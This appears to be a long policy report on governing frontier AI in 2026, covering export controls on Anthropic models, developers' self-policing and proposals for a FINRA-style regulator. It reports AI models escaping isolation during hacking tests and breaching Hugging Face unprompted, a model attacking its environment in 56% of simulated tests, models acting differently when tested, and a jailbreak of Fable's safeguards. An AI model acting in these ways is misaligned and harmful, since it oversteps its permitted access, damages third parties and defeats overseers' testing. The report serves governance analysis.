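Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable had extra safeguards and was open to the public, while only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including foreign employees in the United States, could have access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

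Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Reuters report on the letter, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The immediate cause was that Amazon researchers had found they could bypass Fable's safeguards ("jailbreak" it). A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). A source close to the company denied this, saying officials had first asked it to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes without giving details.

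Anthropic considered the finding minor. It said that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* likewise describes the capabilities in Amazon's report as well short of cutting-edge. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique and promised closer cooperation on testing.

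Critics disagreed about the government's motive. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the dispute over military use, and a commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the new order was another attempt to hurt the company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) more cautiously reported speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out, and called on the Commerce Department to end that speculation by publishing guidance on the threat and on what companies had to do.

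The public evidence is mixed and does not establish that the government acted out of hostility towards Anthropic. The jailbreak was real, and DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. But Anthropic received a legal order backed by the threat of criminal penalties rather than a request.

The procedure was a problem whatever the motive. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand, but insisted the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk. Outsiders could not check that claim because the government had not published the order.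 A company could in principle use a private process like this to get a competitor's product blocked.

Kessler also said companies now knew that the government had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored its voluntary framework for testing models before release. Conner (2026) noted in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*, that the government had still not published that framework. Developers could therefore face penalties for departing from a nominally voluntary process whose terms were not public.

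Self-regulation would not have prevented any of this, because the government used export law, which would still have applied if developers had policed their own safety standards. The episode is also poor evidence against an independent regulator, because a member of the President's cabinet made the decision. Anthropic itself said that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

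Courts gave Anthropic mixed protection in its separate dispute with the Pentagon. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found the supply-chain label unlawful, writing that national security was "not a blank check" for punishing critics, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter its models to stop them performing military tasks, Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judges can limit political misuse, but how far depends on the powers the statute gives the government.

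### Independence from industry and from ministers

An AI regulator would need protection from both developers and ministers, and a safeguard against one may offer little protection against the other. The table adapts New Zealand's proposals and adds protections based on the export-control episode.

| Feature | Against control by industry | Against control by ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Developers cannot choose a majority of the board | An outside panel recommends candidates, and ministers publish reasons for rejecting them |
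| Tenure | Officials must wait before taking jobs with developers | Members serve fixed terms, and ministers can remove them only for serious misconduct or incapacity |
| Funding | Developers cannot withhold or negotiate the levy | Ministers cannot cut the budget to punish a decision |
| Individual cases | Developers provide evidence but do not vote | Ministers cannot order the regulator to open, drop or decide a case |
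| Reasons | The regulator explains why it did not act | The regulator explains why it blocked a model, using criteria that apply to every developer |
| Review | Outsiders can challenge a failure to act | A developer can get a prompt hearing before a judge |

Some of these safeguards conflict. Reserving board seats for industry would make it harder for ministers to dominate the board but easier for developers to do so. A levy would reduce the regulator's dependence on the treasury but increase its dependence on developers, because there would be so few payers. Parliament could limit both kinds of dependence by fixing a formula for the levy and letting the regulator keep a reserve.

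Developers can contribute expertise without deciding cases. After the June episode, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. An independent regulator could adopt or amend such a scale and apply it itself. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, goes a little further and would let developers' technical staff rotate through groups that respond to reported dangers. Staff with a conflict of interest would have to step aside, and each group would be independent of the developers whose reports it received.

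Ministers may still need emergency powers, since some evidence of a threat will be secret and a dangerous model could do harm before a regulator finished its work. A statute could make an emergency order expire after a few days unless a judge who had seen the secret evidence extended it. The statute would also have to cover export controls and similar powers, or ministers could use them to bypass even an independent regulator with strong legal protection.

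## How have frontier AI developers policed themselves so far?

Each frontier AI developer writes its own safety rules, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether it has complied. Developers have kept some commitments that set back their own work, as when OpenAI suspended part of its training in mid-2026 after its models broke into another company's systems. They have also weakened commitments, most clearly in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, and no outside body could hold it to the old wording.

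### Each company judges its own case

A frontier developer investigates itself. This is a weaker arrangement than the old Australian one for lawyers, in which a law society investigated its members, so the people deciding a complaint were at least not the people accused.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's safety rules, covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It is "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development if the model is Critical.

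Before OpenAI releases a model, its staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Senior management can accept or reject its recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outsiders test a model only if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible". Employees can report a suspected breach, but the company itself investigates.

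Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's public log of changes to its policy includes an early case of the company judging its own compliance (Anthropic 2026). In October 2024 it reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It decided that this and several other lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the deadline to six months so that staff would not rush. These decisions may have been sensible, and Anthropic volunteered the information, but the company that broke the rule also assessed the breach and relaxed the rule.

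Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated developers' voluntary commitments on six criteria from political theory and found that they failed four, including accountability. Rost was the only rater, and could not tell whether the failures came from the voluntary design or from the power of the models. But the accountability rating rests simply on developers not having to justify their safety decisions to anyone who could impose consequences. Rost also wrote that no institution could compel a developer to withdraw a model. The export controls of June 2026 did force Anthropic to withdraw two models, but they did not enforce the company's own policy.

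### Commitments that changed

The table compares three commitments before and after the companies rewrote them. The earlier wording comes from OpenAI's 2023 framework, Anthropic's log, and a passage of Anthropic's original policy quoted by PC Gamer.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule on releases, April 2025 | It could release only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place | It can release a High model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" |
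| Anthropic's security standard, May 2025 | The standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It excludes "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" |
| Anthropic's pause, February 2026 | The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures cannot keep up | No such requirement; since April 2026 the text confirms that Anthropic can still choose to pause |

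OpenAI's change is hard to judge because the old scores measured the danger remaining after safeguards, whereas the new thresholds measure what a model can do. The old rule would therefore not necessarily have blocked a model now rated High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI safety blog ailabwatch, called the new version "clearly better" but underspecified. One complaint was that OpenAI generally did not say how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

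OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks. According to Fortune (2025), critics objected that this made testing for disinformation optional. OpenAI said in the framework that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would address persuasion through other policies, such as its ban on using OpenAI products for political campaigning.

A change Anthropic made in May 2025 allowed it to meet its own security standard without showing that it could stop a skilled employee from stealing a model. Anthropic described the change as minor, but Rost reports that outside observers thought it weakened several commitments.

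The loss of the pause commitment matters most. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, called the February 2026 rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic (2026) presented it as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. According to Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In April it added a sentence confirming that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company can do that without a policy, so the sentence did not restore the commitment.

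The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. In Anthropic's defence, the policy was always voluntary, and an earlier version already let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without them. On that view, Anthropic withdrew a promise it had never made unconditionally. That defence would do little to reassure a legislator who had treated the promise as a reason not to regulate.

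Anthropic accepted more scrutiny in other ways. It now publishes safety goals, as well as risk reports that cover all its deployed models. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of those reports, with reviewers it must approve. Anthropic still makes the decisions, though a review could expose a bad one.

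Anthropic also kept a commitment shortly before the rewrite. It had promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by each new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10. It made this promise because it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. Anthropic admitted that these judgements were more subjective than it would like.

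ARI, an advocacy group, alleges more broadly in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its own commitments over the past two years. The changes at OpenAI and Anthropic give this some support, but ARI does not list the episodes it means, and it was campaigning for a federal law at the time.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

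OpenAI faced a harder test of its commitments in mid-2026. While it was measuring its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

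OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. The company therefore had a suitable safeguard but misjudged where to use it.

OpenAI then suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer. It also began to monitor all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models could use tools. If staff cannot dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes, it expects them to stop the activity.

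Meanwhile, OpenAI was developing Astra, a model that had no part in the Hugging Face incident. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had concluded this the night before. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the first of its kind, and declared the company's safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI had restarted the large training run four days earlier.

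Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on which passage of its framework applied. For a model with Critical cyber abilities, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed only parts of Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. But another passage required only additional safeguards for a model that the company forecast would become Critical, and OpenAI complied with that passage. In August, OpenAI told Axios that it was slowing development as the framework required (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A court or regulator might have accepted that claim, but OpenAI wrote both passages and decided which one applied.

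OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On August 18 it said it still had to revise the framework, and two weeks later it rated Astra using the existing threshold. The 2025 statement was more an expectation than a promise, but OpenAI was still settling the details of its strictest safeguards just as it came to need them.

After the incident, OpenAI tested its models in a simulation based on it. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself. Rost also cites research in which models could often tell they were being tested and changed their behaviour, which would be a problem for outside testers too.

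Another dispute concerns the staff who do this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The framework's promises depend on people to carry them out, so a regulator would want to inspect the company's staffing to settle the question, but the public has only the two conflicting accounts.

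### How quickly do developers disclose incidents?

OpenAI announced its concern about Astra within a day, but one quick announcement is little evidence of its usual speed. On September 16 it disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The number of incidents is as hard to interpret as Australian regulators' complaint totals, because a developer that disclosed none might have safer models or might not be looking for problems.

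California now requires developers to report some incidents involving frontier models, but reporting rules do not specify who decides what went wrong. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran its own retrospective tests and concluded that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the breach. That may be true, but an independent investigator could have repeated the tests to check this.

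### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers have an association, the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates its members' work on managing risk. OpenAI lists the Forum among the bodies whose advice it may use when deciding which dangers to track. By April 2026 every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to the Forum, according to Thomas (2026), *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*.

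Joining the Forum is voluntary, no statute gives it power over its members, and no government agency supervises it. It is therefore not a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, which United States brokers must join and which can inspect them, fine them or bar them from the industry. The Forum has no more control over its members than the Bar Association of Queensland had over its own before 2004.

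Competition law may also limit what the Forum can do. Rival companies that agreed to delay their models could face an antitrust case. FINRA can set common standards for competing firms because Congress gave it a statutory role, and Thomas wants Congress to do the same for the Forum.

### Why caution is costly for a single company

Suppose two developers would both prefer that each spend an extra month testing its next model. If only one waits, it may lose customers, and perhaps investors who would have funded the model after that. Everyone, including its rival, shares the benefit of the safer model. Each developer therefore has a commercial reason to skip the extra month, whatever the other does.

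In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) makes a similar argument about preparing for AI emergencies, where one company would bear the cost and many would benefit. The paper also cites experiments based on climate change, in which players had to contribute enough money to avert a disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed even among those who wanted to cooperate. AI developers face similar uncertainty because they have no common threshold for what makes a model dangerous.

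OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A rival without such monitoring could therefore do about a fifth more of the same work with the same chips. OpenAI also said that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

The framework itself allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the rival's release and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions would prevent a full race to the bottom, but they make OpenAI's minimum safeguards depend on the conduct of a less careful company, and OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions.

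Thomas goes too far in arguing that competition left Anthropic no choice but to drop its pause commitment. Six months later, OpenAI held back its largest training run although no law made its rivals do the same. It had just suffered an embarrassing breach, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of all the leading developers. Competition discourages caution, but a developer may still be cautious when the danger is obvious or outsiders are watching. The Queensland Law Society likewise spent more on discipline when it was about to lose control of it.

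### What developers do better than outsiders

Developers' knowledge of their models is hard to transfer to a regulator. Thomas points out that much of it is secret or exists only in the experience of the people who trained the models, and that governments struggle to hire those people, partly because they pay less.

The companies used this knowledge before the law required it. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and OpenAI published its first framework later that year, before the European Union passed its AI Act. They also learned from each other. OpenAI's 2025 framework credits Anthropic with a similar system of reports on capabilities and safeguards, and Meta with some of the criteria for choosing which dangers to track. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document applying parts of its framework to the new legal requirements in California and Europe. The company said that some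 of its internal practices still went further than the law (OpenAI 2026). Rost agrees, despite the poor ratings, that developers have invested more in safety than any law required.

Companies can also change their rules faster than a legislature can. After OpenAI began to suspect on August 7 that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. But companies can relax rules as quickly as they tighten them, and they do not always update them in time. OpenAI's framework was 16 months old when the company said it needed a broader approach.

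In October 2026 OpenAI called on governments to require developers to secure their systems. It argued that its investigations of the Hugging Face incident and other misaligned behaviour showed that the industry needed stronger safety and cybersecurity standards.

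## Who would enforce the standards under American and European arrangements?

The European Commission can already evaluate frontier models, require changes to them and fine their developers. The United States government relies mainly on voluntary agreements. Some American proposals would give enforcement to an industry-funded body under federal supervision, and others would give it to a government regulator. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

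The table compares who would set the standards, who would check compliance and who could stop a release. The second row describes the most detailed of several versions of the supervised industry body. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals are bills or draft bills.

| Arrangement | Sets the standards | Tests models or inspects developers | Can stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
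|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current federal scheme | Each developer | Agencies, with the developer's consent, and auditors the developer hires | Nobody, under the scheme itself | Operating, nonbinding |
| Supervised industry body (Thomas, July) | The industry body, with a federal agency's approval | The industry body's staff | The industry body before release; mainly the agency afterwards | Proposal |
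| ARI's blueprint | Government | Government, perhaps joined later by private verifiers | Government, with court review | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal standards | Independent verification organisations | Government | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator sets up the evaluations | Independent verification organisations | Government, whose approval every release needs | Introduced |
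| SAFE AI Act | Government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
| EU AI Act | Legislature, with a code of practice and technical standards for the detail | European Commission | European Commission | In force |

### The voluntary American scheme

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. LaCasse reports in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* that an earlier version of the order allowed 90 days. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency design the scheme and develop a classified method for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

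The order gives no role to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) pointed out. CAISI has tested models since the Biden administration. Only a month earlier, the Commerce Department had announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

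Developers who join the scheme also let the agencies help choose which trusted partners receive a model early. But the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Under the order alone, officials who found a dangerous ability could only ask the developer to act. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models the same month, it had to use export law.

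On September 29 the White House announced a second executive order and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the Vice President praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

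Although the accord is nonbinding, Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the heads of the government's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of its goals on December 3. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) adds that the companies set January dates for control standards and reviews by their boards.

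Outside auditors would be better than companies judging themselves. However, each developer would hire its own auditor, and a nonbinding accord cannot force the developer to fix the problems the auditor finds. In the terms used for regulating lawyers, this is still self-regulation, with officials watching more closely than before.

Three states have gone further than the federal government by requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. Those laws do not ensure that the frameworks are adequate, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group ARI's blueprint for a federal law.

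### How FINRA regulates brokers

Several American proposals copy FINRA, a private body that regulates brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. More than 3,200 firms belong to it, according to *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy. Brokerage firms must be members to trade securities. Industry fees fund FINRA's US$1.3 billion budget, which Thomas notes is almost as large as the SEC's.

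FINRA writes rules on matters such as fraud, record-keeping and the supervision of employees. Minor changes to the rules take effect on publication, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days. Major changes first need public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC also requires a majority of FINRA's board to be independent of the industry. The board currently has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

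FINRA's staff monitor firms, inspect them and investigate suspected breaches. FINRA can fine a firm, order it to compensate customers, suspend it or ban it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA has more disciplinary power than any Australian law society because it makes the first decision even in the most serious cases.

The SEC used to supervise less closely. When Congress set up the system in the 1930s, the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, said the government would keep a loaded shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. Congress greatly expanded the SEC's powers over rules and discipline in 1975, after self-regulation had left gaps. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the result as a gradual move towards federal administration. Membership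 became generally compulsory only in 1983.

### What FINRA's record shows

FINRA and its predecessor missed serious misconduct, and reform usually came afterwards. In the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, researchers noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring more varied boards, with seats for the public. FINRA created a whistleblower office after Bernie Madoff's enormous, years-long investment fraud was exposed. The SEC had also missed that fraud despite warnings, so the case is not good evidence that a government agency would have done better.

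Critics also say that FINRA is not transparent enough and has a conflict of interest because it spends the fines it collects. The people it investigates have less protection against self-incrimination than they would in a government investigation. Some critics want to abolish such bodies, arguing that they exercise government power without being accountable for it.

The courts have accepted part of this criticism. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge. Hoefer concludes that private regulation is lawful if the government's review is meaningful. But Frazier argues that the more review the Constitution requires, the more the private body takes on the delays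 and procedures it was supposed to avoid.

FINRA's defenders emphasise expertise, speed and cost. Thomas notes that the SEC has compared the FINRA model with alternatives and consistently concluded that its advantages outweigh the risks of capture and of rules that protect established firms. That endorsement deserves some weight, but the SEC is not a neutral judge, because without FINRA it would need roughly twice its present budget or have to inspect far fewer firms.

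Neither side shows how much misconduct FINRA catches. Thomas, Frazier and Hoefer all argue from its powers and from particular scandals, and none gives a rate of detection or punishment. A total of fines would not settle the question, because it would leave out the cases FINRA dropped or never found. Queensland's prosecution figures were hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Is a self-regulatory organisation self-regulation?

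Despite its name, a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a form of co-regulation, because a public agency can override it. FINRA also resembles an ordinary association less than a law society does, because most of its governors come from outside the industry.

On discipline, however, an SRO is closer to self-regulation than the New South Wales system for lawyers, in which a public Commissioner sees every complaint first. FINRA opens and decides its own cases, and the SEC may not get involved unless a firm appeals. A firm has no reason to appeal when FINRA drops its case, so if FINRA was wrong to drop it, the SEC would have to discover the mistake itself and use its own power to enforce the law. The ACT's system for solicitors has a similar weakness.

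An AI body not backed by statute would be even closer to self-regulation. Developers could leave it if they disliked its decisions, as they can leave the Frontier Model Forum, their existing association.

### Four proposals for an industry-funded AI body

Thomas proposed an SRO for AI in April 2026. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adopted a similar design, which it called a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO). In July, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a "Standards Body" that would test models before release in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Three days later, Bloomberg reported, in an article republished by Claims Journal, that Bessent had helped develop a similar plan.

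| | Thomas, April | Google, June | Hassabis, July | Bessent plan, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | One seat for each developer, plus independent directors | Independent directors and industry representatives | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Not reported |
| Funding | Fees from developers | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear |
| Powers | Write binding rules, fine developers, suspend models, ban developers | Set and enforce standards, verify safety practices before release, oversee audits | Design and run tests with federal agencies and national laboratories | Vet the safety of models |
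| Supervisor | A new federal agency | Possibly Commerce, Treasury or Energy | Federal, but unnamed | SEC |
| When compulsory | As soon as a statute creates it | Membership for any frontier developer; testing by auditors might become compulsory later | Once the tests have proved effective | Unclear |

Thomas (2026) revised the April design at the end of July in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Developers would elect the industry's governors instead of each holding a seat, and there would be two or three more independent governors than industry ones. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the organisation, so that no developer could threaten to withhold a large part of the budget. The Commerce Department would supervise the organisation through a new agency built from part of CAISI.

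The proposals differ most on when developers would have to obey. Thomas wants a statute that makes membership compulsory. Hassabis would begin with developers voluntarily sharing models up to 30 days before release, much as they can under the June order. Developers would have to pass the tests to release a model in the United States once the process was "effective and robust", but Hassabis does not say who would decide this. If developers had a say, they could prolong the voluntary stage by continuing to find fault with the tests.

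Google's design is the least strict in its early years. Until agreed standards exist, auditors would check once a year whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. The auditors would see a fixed set of documents, let the developer plan corrections before the report was final, and send the report confidentially to the FARO. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, described these audits as voluntary when introducing the paper. Later, developers might have to let outside auditors test their models against common standards.

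Such an audit could still be useful. In the Astra case, for example, an auditor could have questioned OpenAI's reading of its own framework. But an audit against a company's own framework cannot show whether the framework is strict enough, and a developer could avoid a bad result by promising less.

### How an AI version of FINRA would enforce its rules

Of these proposals, only Thomas's July design describes enforcement in detail. It would apply to any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations computers perform. Only a handful of models exceed this level. Because the threshold determines which companies pay and vote, the federal agency would control it and could later replace it with a test of what models can do.

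Enforcement staff, separate from the technical staff who design the tests, would inspect a developer's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before anyone used them, even inside the company. If the developer disputed a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy. Formal hearings would be rare, and the developer could appeal to the board, then to the agency and then to a federal court. The industry body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, so that the agency could keep its resources for large fines and for suspending models already in use.

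An industry body might write one undemanding set of rules and then stop. To prevent this, the agency could request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. It could also prosecute developers directly and punish the body for failing to enforce its rules. The Queensland Law Society's response to the threat of losing its role offers some support for this approach. But the threat would work only if the agency had enough expertise to carry it out.

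Thomas also borrows from the professions. Each developer would appoint safety officers, and those who approved its safety tests might need a licence from the industry body, similar to a lawyer's practising certificate. An officer who signed a false report could lose the licence, while one who refused to sign could use theirs at another company. The other proposals regulate companies, so they would not give employees the same reason to resist pressure from their managers.

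Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas therefore relies on the industry body's board for independence from the President. Only the board could remove its members, but this protection would be partial because the agency under the President's control would still approve the body's rules and budget and could veto new board members.

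Foreign developers would have to meet the same standards but would have no vote. Companies that offer American customers models that anyone can download, such as many Chinese ones, would be responsible for those models. Determined individuals could still use an unapproved model, as Thomas concedes, so the rules would mainly affect businesses.

### Should one body have all these powers?

Frazier accepts much of the case for private expertise but would have separate bodies test for different dangers, each under the agency that already deals with that subject. A body for biological risks might answer to the Department of Health and Human Services, for example. Private bodies could set technical standards, test models and perform audits, but a federal agency would have to make or promptly review any decision to punish a developer or block a model.

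In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose dividing the work by function. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but the work of defining what counts as safe would be funded only from outside the industry. Research institutions and non-profit groups would conduct the evaluations. Nguyen and Tabassi are former chief AI officials at the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute. They and Duffy warn that an AI regulator's findings could help an attacker and that its access to every unreleased model would make it a target for spies, a problem FINRA has never faced.

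These proposals account for the different kinds of authority needed to write a test and to ban a product. They would also create new boundaries between regulators' responsibilities, which could be disputed. For example, a model that helped someone hack a biological laboratory could fall under two bodies, and each might leave the case to the other. Australian regulators had similar trouble deciding who should investigate complaints, even with only two bodies involved.

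Hassabis had hoped to see an industry-funded regulator working "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), but none had opened by early December. The White House was reviewing Bessent's plan in July, and in September Hoefer said the administration was reportedly still considering such a body. The accord the administration announced at the end of that month has no comparable legal force. Thomas thinks the President could sponsor a voluntary version of the regulator under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets companies cooperate on national defence without breaking competition rules. Congress would still have to grant any binding power.

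### A government regulator with private help

ARI's blueprint keeps every binding decision with the government. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and that spend at least US$100 million a year on training. Each developer would publish a safety framework, and the regulator would set minimum standards for all. The regulator could change the technical details but never lower the margin of safety, so developers could not weaken their commitments below the federal minimum.

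Government staff would check whether each developer followed its framework and whether the framework meets the federal standards. Private verifiers might eventually help with the first check, but ARI would never let anyone outside government decide the second. The distinction addresses the main weakness in Google's early audits, which would cover only whether a developer followed its framework.

The regulator would bring in private verifiers in stages, and only where it had certified that enough competent ones existed. At first they would work alongside government examiners. Later, two verifiers would examine each area of risk, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer. The government would continue to conduct some examinations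 itself, which should help it keep the skill to recognise when an examination has been done poorly.

In an emergency, senior officials could halt the development or use of a model immediately. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. Developers would report every quarter on how far AI was automating their own research, and would report any major change within four business days. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

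The blueprint depends on the government recruiting people who can examine frontier models. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. Thomas doubts that Congress would do enough, since a skilled AI engineer costs about US$1 million a year and Congress does not normally let civil servants earn that much. This is a practical argument for an industry-funded body, and Congress could greatly weaken it by paying examiners more.

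### The three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have put a three-year block on certain state laws about developing AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the narrower bill on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

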